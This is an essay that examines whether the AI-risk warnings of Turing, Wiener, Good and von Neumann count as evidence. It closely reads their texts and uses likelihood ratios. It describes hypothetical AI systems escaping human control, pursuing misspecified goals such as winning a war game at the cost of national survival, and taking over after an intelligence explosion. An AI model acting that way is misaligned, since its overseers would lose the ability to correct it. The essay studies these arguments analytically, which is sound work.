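# Whether early computing pioneers' worries count as evidence about AI risk

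## What are people trying to show when they quote Turing, Wiener and Good?

Between about 1950 and 1970, several founders of computing wrote that machines might surpass humans in intelligence and escape human control. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) today often quote them, especially the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good. The quotations appear in scientific reports, parliamentary speeches, news features and campaign literature. Whether a quotation gives a reason to believe the warning depends partly on what the person quoting it is trying to show, and speakers often leave that vague.

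In a typical case from 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts do not regard superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, as a threat to humanity. He was criticising the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had argued that such systems might prove disastrous, and he cited a survey of AI researchers. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked researchers only when superintelligence would arrive. He then took the answer "more than 25 years", which 67.5 per cent of them chose, as a sign that they saw no threat. Russell had chosen that answer himself, though he did see a threat. Dafoe and Russell added that those who had pointed to the risks included "such luminaries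 as Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I.J. Good, and Marvin Minsky", none of whom, to their knowledge, had called superintelligence imminent.

Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936 and later broke German naval ciphers at Bletchley Park. Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park and later became a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics. Minsky (1927–2016), an American, helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave AI research its name, and co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. All four were pioneers, meaning people who helped found computing, cybernetics or AI research. Pioneers in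 this sense range from Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer in the 1840s, to the AI researchers of the early 1970s.

The AI risk that Turing, Wiener and Good supposedly foresaw is one of many dangers people now attach to AI. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI systems able to automate AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that comes from Good. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), they feared that change might come too fast for society to absorb, that power might escape its usual checks, and that AI systems might slip out of human control. AI risk here means the last of these, where the result is catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science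 that Bengio chairs, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find the idea implausible. Fraud and unemployment may also be serious harms, but a quotation about machines taking control isn't relevant to them.

### Three claims that one quotation can serve

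Someone who quotes Turing on machines taking control may be making any of three claims. The mildest, about legitimacy, is that the worry is old and respectable, since serious people held it long before chatbots existed or AI companies could profit from it. A stronger claim, about attention, is that governments or researchers ought to look into the worry. The strongest is that the worry is true, or at least more probable because these people held it, and this claim uses the quotation as evidence.

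Showing that worry about AI is legitimate takes little more than accurate quotation, but showing that it deserves attention also takes an argument about the stakes, which Good supplied. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about the subject, reprints a 1970 passage in which Good argued that even a small chance of an "ultraintelligent machine" arriving soon was worth discussing, because the repercussions would be so enormous. That argument works even at quite low probabilities because it calls only for discussion, which takes little effort.

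A worry can pass both of these tests and still be false. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere and burn up the planet. Quoting him would have shown that the worry was respectable and worth checking, since he was one of the ablest physicists in the American bomb effort and the whole planet was at stake. But Hans Bethe and others calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and the first bomb test, in July 1945, confirmed their conclusion.

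The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the pioneers almost purely to show that worries about loss of control are legitimate. Its section on the subject opens by saying that these concerns have "deep historical roots" and names Turing, Good and Wiener as "foundational figures in computing". (The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called them "AI pioneers", which fits Wiener and Good less well.) The rest of the section neither mentions the three nor relies on their views. It examines whether AI systems will have the capabilities to undermine human control, whether they will tend to use those capabilities, and whether people will deploy them in settings where they could.

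Even an appeal to legitimacy can fail if the quotation is a poor guide to its author's views, and these quotations mostly circulate as fragments. Jeff Kaufman wrote in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026), the day after he attended a protest for AI regulation, that he had only ever seen Good's most famous paper cited for a single paragraph. He then read the whole paper and found that it opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. The headline of TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* (August 2026) quotes Shannon, the founder of information theory, picturing a time when humans will be to robots "what dogs are to humans". TechRadar presented this as a warning about superintelligent AI. Shannon predicts in the fragment that robots will rank above humans, but a reader cannot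 tell from it whether he minded.

The clearest example of quoting a pioneer to draw attention to AI risk is a speech by Britain's technology secretary. *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit* is the published text of her opening speech at the first such summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Donelan told the delegates that some of the risks on their agenda were contentious, then quoted Good, whom she introduced as Turing's codebreaking colleague at Bletchley, on how it is sometimes worthwhile "to take science fiction seriously". She went on to ask for a more scientific and empirical discussion, so she probably did not mean Good's word to replace that science. She had also quoted a hopeful pioneer, J. C. R. Licklider, on the intellectually exciting years that computers might bring.

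An emeritus professor of computer ethics at De Montfort University was less careful in an article that Stuff reprinted from The Conversation in 2025. He wrote that "five giants of the past", including Turing, Wiener and Lovelace, "prompt us to think very carefully about AI". That only asks readers to pay attention. But one of the five is George Orwell, who, as the professor concedes, never considered AI, and whose remarks about machines become relevant only if the reader substitutes the word "AI". The professor ends by guessing that all five would have seen recent developments as fools rushing in, and so he uses as evidence an opinion that none of them gave.

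Politicians can move within a sentence from saying that a warning was ignored to implying that it was right. Near the end of *AI Systems: Risks*, a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones recalled that Turing had warned in 1951 "that machines would take control". Crediting Russell, he said that humanity's response resembled telling an alien civilisation that we were out of office. He was criticising people for not responding, but that criticism is fair only if the warning was probably true, since nobody blames a government for ignoring a false alarm. Clement-Jones also left out a condition in Turing's sentence. Speakers in the same debate also cited living authorities. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened the debate and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with his speech, cited the head of MI5, Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies,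 according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

Russell has used the 1951 line so often that in one talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he told the audience that many of them would have heard it before. A slightly altered version also heads the published text of his speech at a 2024 banquet in Oslo, *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?*. He came closest to treating Turing's worry as evidence at a summit in India, where, NDTV reported, he cited Turing's prediction that machines could "outstrip our feeble powers", said that humanity still has no answer to how it would keep control, and added that we seem to be losing control today. This presents Turing's prediction as starting to come true. The argument depends mostly on whether Russell is right about present-day systems. If he is, Turing gets some credit for having seen it early, and perhaps the rest of his forecast becomes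 a little more believable.

Campaigners sometimes mention a pioneer to name an idea rather than to invoke his authority. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *The Problem* (2024), it describes how an AI that improves itself could become better at improving itself, and uses "I.J. Good's 'intelligence explosion'" as a label for this feedback loop. Removing his name would not change the strength of the argument. For authority, MIRI cites Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom it describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field.

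Dafoe and Russell's list partly answers Etzioni's appeal to expert opinion. He had claimed that few of "the people who should really know" saw a threat, and they named four people who surely knew something and did see one. Mostly, however, the list shows that the worry did not start with Bostrom. Their reason for thinking the worry correct is an argument, which they credit to Wiener in 1960, about the danger of deploying an optimising process more intelligent than the humans who set its objectives. They can hardly have believed that eminence settles such questions, since the same reply recalls that Ernest Rutherford, "perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist", dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

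People who take AI risk seriously have disagreed about what the history is good for. When Muehlhauser posted his timeline, the commenter Wei Dai doubted that knowing who first had which idea would help anyone decide what to do now. Another, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that the timeline could signal to casual readers that publications on the subject go back many decades, which is the legitimacy claim. Muehlhauser hoped that it would reduce "unwarranted hero worship". He also hoped that it would help people estimate how often others arrive at the worry independently, which is part of the evidence claim.

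### When a quotation is evidence

Testimony is what a person says, when someone else treats their saying it as a reason to believe it. Everyone relies on testimony, for example to know their own date of birth. A reader who accepts Good's conclusion about self-improving machines because Good was clever is relying on testimony, while a reader who follows his reasoning and finds it sound is relying on the argument. The claim that the pioneers' worries are evidence about AI risk is a claim about testimony, so far as it rests on who the pioneers were.

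A fact is evidence for a claim if the fact is more to be expected when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the fact if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the fact if the claim is false)

The fact supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and isn't evidence either way if the ratio is exactly 1. Turing and Good used this ratio at Bletchley Park to weigh clues about German cipher settings.

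Suppose 80 per cent of houses with a leaking pipe have a damp patch on the ceiling, and 20 per cent of houses without a leak have one too, from condensation. The patch then has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20, or 4, which means that finding one multiplies the odds of a leak by 4. If one house in ten has a leak, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a damp patch raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. The patch is good evidence of a leak, but a house with one still probably has no leak. If condensation also marked 80 per cent of houses without a leak, the ratio would be 1 and finding a patch would not change the odds.

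The worries that Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky voiced are evidence of AI risk only to the extent that they were more likely to voice them if the risk is real than if it is not. People who quote them rarely ask how likely they were to do so if the risk is not real, which is the harder question. Muehlhauser's timeline gives some reason to think it might have been fairly likely. It begins in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would come to rule over humans and called for their destruction, and it includes Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill all but one human. Neither writer had seen a computer, so people can arrive at this fear without having learned anything from computers. The pioneers' version may still have drawn on what they knew about computers, in which case it would be stronger evidence.

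Citing the pioneers as evidence draws four objections. Judging an idea by its origin looks like the genetic fallacy, the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from. The quotations may also be selected to leave out people who disagree. Critics add that the pioneers got their dates wrong and never saw modern AI. Sceptics can quote pioneers too, beginning with Lovelace, who thought that humans would have to originate whatever Babbage's engine produced. Stuff reprints her warning against "exaggerated ideas" of its powers.

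## What did the worried pioneers say, and did they mean it?

Lord Clement-Jones took his words about machines taking control from the last sentence of a radio talk by Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the Turing test, had already made Turing's case that machines could think, and he soon took the subject to the BBC. He wrote "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" in about 1951 for *The '51 Society*, a Manchester programme in which a panel discussed each guest's talk. He gave "Can Digital Computers Think?" on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, the BBC's most intellectual station. Most of what people quote from him about human control comes from the closing paragraphs of these two talks.

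Typescripts of both survive among Turing's papers, and the philosopher Jack Copeland printed them in *The Essential Turing* (2004), so nobody doubts the words are his. Listeners may have heard slightly different words. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that no recording of the May talk survives, although BBC staff typed a transcript from one. A Third Programme broadcast typically drew about 90,000 listeners in those years. Turing prepared these statements for the public and had time to choose his words.

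### What Turing said about control

In his "Heretical Theory" talk, Turing questioned the commonplace that "you cannot make a machine to think for you". He argued that people could build machines that would "simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely", including its mistakes. He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it English and games, using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain.

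Near the end of his talk, Turing asked his listeners to assume, "for the sake of argument", that thinking machines were a genuine possibility, and to consider the consequences. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they would probably be mistaken, because people would have plenty to do trying to keep up. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", since the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. Turing concluded that we should eventually have to "expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* for how it would happen.

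Short quotations usually leave out both the opening assumption and the novel. Omitting the assumption matters less. Turing had spent most of the talk arguing that such machines could exist, so he was asking sceptical listeners to grant for a few minutes something he already believed. With the assumption included, his prediction becomes a conditional warning that if machines come to think as well as people do, we should expect them to take control. He offered very little support for that conditional. Machines that argue with one another and never die might well become cleverer than people, but Turing did not explain why cleverer machines would end up in charge.

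The closest he came to an explanation was the reference to Butler. The narrator of *Erewhon* (1872) discovers a country whose people destroyed much of their machinery after a scholar persuaded them that machines were evolving faster than humans and would one day rule. Butler describes people coming to depend on machines, spending more and more of their lives tending them, and ending up rather as horses and dogs have under humans, all without a revolt by the machines. Anyone who reads only that the machines will "take control" is likely to picture a revolt, while a listener who knew the novel would have pictured people slowly giving up their independence.

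"Can Digital Computers Think?" contains no such prediction. Turing argued there that a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine, so if a brain is such a machine, a suitably programmed computer can imitate it. He then addressed what he called the irrational arguments against thinking machines. He said many people opposed the idea simply because they did not like it, and he could see why it was unpleasant. A thinking machine might turn out to be cleverer than its makers, and Turing wondered where that would leave us. People might manage to keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought we would still feel humbled as a species.

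He added that the pig or the rat might in theory supersede us too, but that nobody worries about this because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

Either side can quote this passage selectively to support its view. Without "if it comes at all" and "remote", Turing sounds as if he expected the danger soon. Oxford University Press's blog post *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, which presents him as a voice of sanity amid hysteria, quotes only the word "remote" and omits "but not astronomically remote". The full passage describes a danger, mainly to human pride, that might be centuries away. Turing allowed that people might still be able to turn the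 machines off. He didn't mention deaths or ruin, and he ended the talk by recommending the attempt to build a thinking machine, because it would help people find out how they think.

### Was Turing joking?

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take any of this. Copeland, introducing the "Heretical Theory" talk, calls its closing vision "hackneyed" and adds, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." He was criticizing the imagery, which science fiction had worn out by 2004, and expressed no view on whether Turing meant it. His next sentence credits Turing with a "profound grasp" of what computers might become, at a time when the only ones were tiny and could do only the simplest tasks.

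In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes Turing's response to fears of runaway machines as "gentle mockery", though with "a serious edge". In her view, he seemed almost to welcome the humbling of the human race.

A good deal of evidence supports her. The passage about the pig and the rat comes from a discussion of irrational arguments, and it is funny. In his 1950 paper, Turing had considered the objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate. He thought consolation was a more fitting response than refutation, and suggested that people might find it in the transmigration of souls. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of that paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

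Her reading fits Turing's treatment of the alarm better than his treatment of the event. He could laugh at people's fear and still expect what they feared. He described the event with the careful qualifications people use for things they believe, which a joke would hardly need. He said "if it comes at all" and "almost certainly," and called the prospect remote but not astronomically so.

Some of the textual evidence for irony is also weaker than it looks. Turing cited Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* in the "Heretical Theory" talk, but the line about the pig and the rat comes from the May talk, in which he never mentions Butler. Oxford University Press's post joins the two, arguing that Turing signalled irony by citing the novel and then "added" the line. Citing *Erewhon* was not necessarily ironic either. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* lists the novel's chapters on machines in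 its bibliography, alongside papers by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alonzo Church.

Proudfoot quotes another line that reads differently in context. She writes that Turing ended "chillingly" with the words "I cannot offer any such comfort". The comfort he meant was an assurance that some human characteristic, such as writing good English, would always be beyond machines. By then he had moved on from the subject of danger to what machines could do.

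Turing's refusal to offer comfort of this kind is still informative, because the other speakers in the series did offer it. Jones found repeated reassurances in the scripts that the work was not leading towards "electronic brains", and counted Turing as something of an exception. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist who opened the series, had told listeners that the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". When Turing remarked that speakers on this subject usually offer a grain of comfort, he was plainly serious about disagreeing with his colleagues in public.

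Bernardo Gonçalves, who has studied Turing's irony at length, reads the talks as satire with a serious point. In his reading, Turing believed that intelligent machines were possible, and mocked intellectuals who would sacrifice independent thought to protect their own standing. Machines that did intellectual work would make such people ordinary, and might spread power more widely.

The "Heretical Theory" talk fits this interpretation well. The only opponents Turing singles out are intellectuals afraid for their jobs, and he compares the likely hostility to the religious intolerance of Galileo's day. The May talk fits less well, because there Turing describes humans "as a species" being humbled and says only that "many people" dislike the idea. He doesn't express the hope that machines would spread power in either talk. Gonçalves infers it from Turing's other writings and his life, and it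 remains an attractive conjecture.

Turing was probably serious about the possibility of machines taking control and playful about the fear of it. Denis Williams, a Cambridge contemporary, recalled that Turing often mixed joking with seriousness and cared a great deal about intellectual honesty. Turing did not clearly say in either talk that machines in control would be a bad thing. His 1950 paper mildly suggests the opposite, since he wrote there of the *hope* that machines would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field.

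If Turing did welcome the prospect, his testimony supports only half of what people cite it for. It would still be evidence that machines might surpass people and take charge, but not that the result would be catastrophic, and calling him a worried pioneer would be a stretch. His evidence on the loss of control might even be slightly stronger, since fear could not have led him to exaggerate. But hope can also make people exaggerate, and so can the pleasure of provoking an audience, which Turing presumably felt when he titled his talk "A Heretical Theory".

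### Wiener's change of mind

Nobody suspects Wiener of joking. The difficulty with him is that he did not always say the same thing.

Wiener was reassuring in a 1952 paper, "The Future of Automatic Machinery". Samuel (1981), in a commentary also titled *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes its main claims. Wiener held that if people put themselves before their means of production, the age of the machine might be a great flowering of prosperity and culture. He thought machines stood at a much lower level of organisation than the human organism. In his view, their dangers did not come from any independent will, and were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

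Arthur Samuel, who made the selection, was the IBM engineer behind the best-known game-playing program of the day, and he disagreed publicly with Wiener's later warnings. He therefore had a motive to make the early paper look as calm and the change as sharp as possible. In the same commentary he describes the older Wiener as having "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". The insult is still useful evidence of Wiener's sincerity, because Samuel could not have thought him both obsessed and insincere.

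The change was less of a reversal than Samuel suggests. Between the two papers, in the 1954 edition of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had already compared a learning machine to a genie that need not decide as its owner would. The main danger in his 1960 article is also close to that of a machine that embodies our own stupidity. He did not think in either year that machines would come to hate people or crave power. But by 1960 he had stopped using the word "merely" and had come to think that human stupidity could be fatal once a machine carried it out quickly enough.

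Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article that grew out of a December 1959 lecture in Chicago, begins by attacking the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and the inference that a machine must therefore always remain subject to its makers. For this reason, Wiener complained, people had "pooh-poohed" Butler's prediction that machines might take over. Turing and Wiener both drew on Butler, so neither was starting from nothing. Wiener argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them "both effective and dangerous".

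Wiener first had to show that a machine can surprise its maker, and he used programs that played checkers. A simple program scores each legal move by adding up factors such as the pieces won or lost, the squares it controls and how freely its pieces can move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. It then plays the move with the highest score. An opponent who finds its weak spot can exploit it forever. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. It periodically stops playing to work out which weights would have best fit the games it won, then resumes with those weights. In his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gave the example of a machine that might change the relative importance of three factors from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. The programmer wrote the procedure for changing the weights but did not choose the new weights.

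After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a checkers program that learned could beat the man who had written it. Wiener concluded that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The example is weaker than that phrase suggests. The programmer could not foresee the program's moves, but he could stop the game whenever he liked. He was also not a strong player, and Wiener reported in 1964 that he could win again after some instruction and practice. The program shows that a machine can behave in ways its maker cannot foresee, which is necessary to Wiener's case but far from sufficient.

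Wiener's next worry was speed. He granted that people could in principle eventually understand anything a machine did, but they might not understand it until the machine had finished. A driver who reacts a second too late hits the wall, however well he understands cars. Wiener, who had worked with neurologists, compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he receives no information about the position of his limbs. In the same way, the operators of a fast machine might have a working off switch and not know until too late that they needed to use it. In his remark about turning off the power at strategic moments, Turing took for granted that somebody could recognise those moments.

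A machine can act too fast for correction without being cleverer than its operators, and Wiener said that machines often surpass people at a task without in any way surpassing their intelligence. His argument therefore doesn't require the machine to be more intelligent than people, whereas the version Dafoe and Russell credited to him does. He even thought that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain was better.

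Speed and surprise do harm only if the machine isn't doing what its owners want. The last step in the argument is that the machine may not do what they want, because people are bad at saying what that is. Wiener illustrated this with stories in which magic does exactly what people ask. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot remember the words that stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener added that a factory owner who programs his plant for maximum output may be bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

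His most serious example was nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to launch the weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, which need rules for who wins. If those rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

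Wiener concluded from these points that if we use a machine we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell and others now quote this warning, which is conditional. If there is time to interfere, a badly chosen purpose wastes money but is not dangerous, as in the bottle factory if the owner visits in time. If the purpose is right, speed is a benefit. The danger comes from giving the wrong purpose to a machine that acts too fast for us to interfere, and Wiener did not estimate how often people would be foolish enough to do so.

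The article also contains a separate argument, about slavery, which does depend on intelligence. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but no slave can be completely both. Wiener imagined educated Greek slaves who in practice ran the lives of their duller Roman masters. As machines operate at a higher and higher level, he wrote, Butler's catastrophe "comes nearer and nearer". This argument is much closer to Turing's sentence about control than the one about purposes is, but Wiener, like Turing, gave little support for his claim. He did not explain how a machine would come to have wishes of its own, as the Greek slaves did.

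### *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener died in March 1964, so *God and Golem, Inc* is one of his last statements on the subject. Its warning is blunter than the one in *Science*. "A goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals", he wrote, unless we design it to. He gave the example of a machine programmed to win a war game, which will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless its programmers include survival in the definition of victory.

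Wiener also explained why it is hard to tell a machine exactly what we want. People normally get what they want by trying something, seeing how it turns out and changing course, so they rarely have to state the whole wish in advance. If nobody can inspect a machine until it has finished, its designers can't correct it along the way and have to foresee everything at the start. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree.

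Engineers of the time trusted "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, as when a faulty pump empties itself instead of exploding. Wiener accepted that these were useful against dangers somebody already understood, but thought they were of very little value against an unrecognised one. His example was a remote danger that would exterminate the human race. This is the closest he came to present-day talk of extinction. He didn't say that machines would cause it, though the context leaves little doubt that he thought they might.

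Wiener directed much of his anger in the book at people. He attacked "gadget worshipers", who prefer machines to human subordinates because machines never talk back, and officials who would let a device decide to avoid feeling responsible. His remedy was to keep people involved in the work. He thought machine translation, for example, would work best with an expert human translator as critic and teacher. He was also enthusiastic about artificial hands that amputees could control with their own nerve signals.

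Wiener thought overpopulation, not machines, was "by far the most serious danger confronting mankind at the moment". Anyone who cites his alarm about machines as a reason to share it ought to admit that he was more alarmed about overpopulation, and few people today would share that fear on his authority.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good's argument is the most abstract of the group and probably the most influential. He published it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper mostly about how brains might store meanings and how a machine might do the same. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could, and those machines could design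 better ones still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

The first inference follows from the definition, but "unquestionably" is too strong for the rest. A machine that beats any single person at design may still fall short of the thousands of people, with their laboratories and factories, who together produce a new generation of computers. Each improvement might also be harder to find than the one before, which would slow the process. Good's argument makes an explosion plausible, but how plausible depends on facts about the difficulty of research that nobody had in 1965.

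Good's most famous conclusion from the intelligence explosion was that people would never need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Just afterwards, he complained that people outside science fiction so rarely made this point, and made the remark about taking science fiction seriously that Donelan quoted at Bletchley Park.

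The proviso is the only warning in that passage, and it is strange because Good expected the designers to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, rather than work it out beforehand. The machine would tell them only if it was already fairly obedient, and Good did not say how likely that was. A reader who wants a warning can find one in the proviso, since anyone who states a condition admits that it may fail. But Good's own mood was different. As Kaufman noticed, Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine.

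Later in the paper, Good tried, half playfully, to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative, and mentioned that the human race might become redundant. He acknowledged that these remarks might seem fanciful, but to him they were "very real and urgent". So he was sincere, and in 1965 he was hopeful but saw a serious risk. Quoting the proviso without the opening sentence makes him seem worried rather than hopeful.

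Good seems to have become worried later. The evidence comes from *Our Final Invention* (2013), a book by the documentary film-maker James Barrat. In 1998 Good received a Computer Pioneer Award and wrote some autobiographical notes for the occasion. He explained that he had written the opening sentence of his 1965 paper during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that the word "survival" in it should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humans to lemmings.

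According to Barrat, Good neither published these notes nor read them out at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant. The notes are therefore in Good's own words, which makes them better evidence than a remembered conversation. But the public has only the extracts that Barrat chose, and his book argues that AI threatens to end the human era. There is no particular reason to doubt the extracts, since they fit what Good had said about the uncertain sign and the playful third person sounds like him.

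The notes matter because they contain the plainest statement by any of these men that machines would take over and that the result would be disastrous. But they are short, and Good says only that he "suspects" it. The one reason he gives is rivalry between nations, which is a political judgement that adds nothing to the mathematics of 1965. He might have reached it without any technical expertise.

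### Von Neumann at second hand

John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-American mathematician, helped to design the early electronic computers and co-founded game theory. He often appears in lists of people who foresaw the dangers of AI because of one sentence that his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote in a 1958 tribute to him in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs "as we know them" could not continue.

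Ulam was summarising a conversation he had taken part in, and he used no quotation marks. The word "singularity" may therefore have been his own, and a reader cannot tell which ideas came from him and which from von Neumann. But Ulam knew von Neumann very well and was writing soon after von Neumann's death, so it would be unreasonable to doubt that they had some such conversation.

The sentence describes technological change as speeding up and seemingly heading for a break in history. It does not mention intelligent machines, anyone losing control of anything, or life being worse after the break. The link with AI came later, mainly through the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 used "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Vinge remarked that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of ordinary technological progress.

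Von Neumann described his worries first-hand in a 1955 *Fortune* essay, "Can We Survive Technology?". He feared that the earth had become too small for the powers technology was giving people, and he wrote about nuclear weapons and deliberate changes to the climate. He also considered automation, but not the possibility that machines would escape control. He said that there was no complete recipe for safety, and asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence. Nothing in the essay shows that he was worried about AI risk.

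| Speaker | Date | Claim | Sincerity | First-hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, "Heretical Theory" | about 1951 | If machines can think, expect them to outstrip people and take control, as in *Erewhon* | Serious about the possibility; may have welcomed it | Yes, typescript |
| Turing, "Can Digital Computers Think?" | May 1951 | Machines might surpass people and humble them; remote but not astronomically remote | Serious about the possibility; teasing about the fear | Yes, typescript |
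| Wiener | 1952 | Machines have no independent will; their dangers are those of human stupidity | Sincere | His words, as selected by a critic |
| Wiener | 1960 | A fast learning machine with the wrong purpose may do disastrous harm before anyone can stop it | Sincere | Yes, article |
| Wiener | 1964 | The same, and failsafe devices cannot guard against dangers that nobody has recognised | Sincere, though he feared overpopulation more | Yes, book |
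| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machines would set off an intelligence explosion; survival depends on building one, provided that it is docile | Sincere, and mostly hopeful | Yes, paper |
| Good | 1998 | "Survival" should perhaps read "extinction"; competition makes a takeover unpreventable | Apparently sincere | His own unpublished notes, through Barrat |
| Von Neumann | by 1957 | Accelerating technology seems to approach a break in human history; no mention of AI | Probably sincere | No, Ulam's summary of a conversation |

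## When is an expert's opinion evidence?

A sincere speaker can still be unreliable. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed, who hears someone nearby naming the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe what he hears, until he opens his eyes and finds the speaker blindfolded and facing away from the road. Turing, Wiener and Good meant most of what they said about machines, but whether their statements are evidence depends on how much they were in a position to know about the subject.

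### Why anyone's word is evidence

David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we trust witnesses because we have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses" and found that people mostly remember well, tend to tell the truth and are ashamed when caught lying. How far to trust a report depends on how often reports of that kind have turned out to be true. A mathematician's theorem and his forecast for the next century are different kinds of report. Turing had an excellent record with theorems, but nobody has a record of correct statements about what machines cleverer than people would do.

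Hume also thought that testimony loses force as the event it describes becomes stranger. He defended an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost, since nothing in the prince's experience resembled it. The prince was wrong, but by Hume's standards he reasoned well. Likelihood ratios show how this is possible. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 999 that machines will take control, and hears testimony with a likelihood ratio of 4, ends up at 4 to 999, or about 0.4 per cent. The testimony has roughly quadrupled the probability, but it is still tiny.

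The philosopher C. A. J. Coady attacked Hume's account in his 1992 book *Testimony*. According to the *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony*, he objects that no individual has checked more than a small fraction of the reports they rely on. Humanity as a whole may have found testimony reliable, but each of us knows that only because other people say so, which makes the justification circular. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, replies that readers have misunderstood which regularities Hume had in mind. Hume's remarks about memory and shame suggest a way to avoid the circularity, since a person can learn what people are generally like from a modest number of acquaintances.

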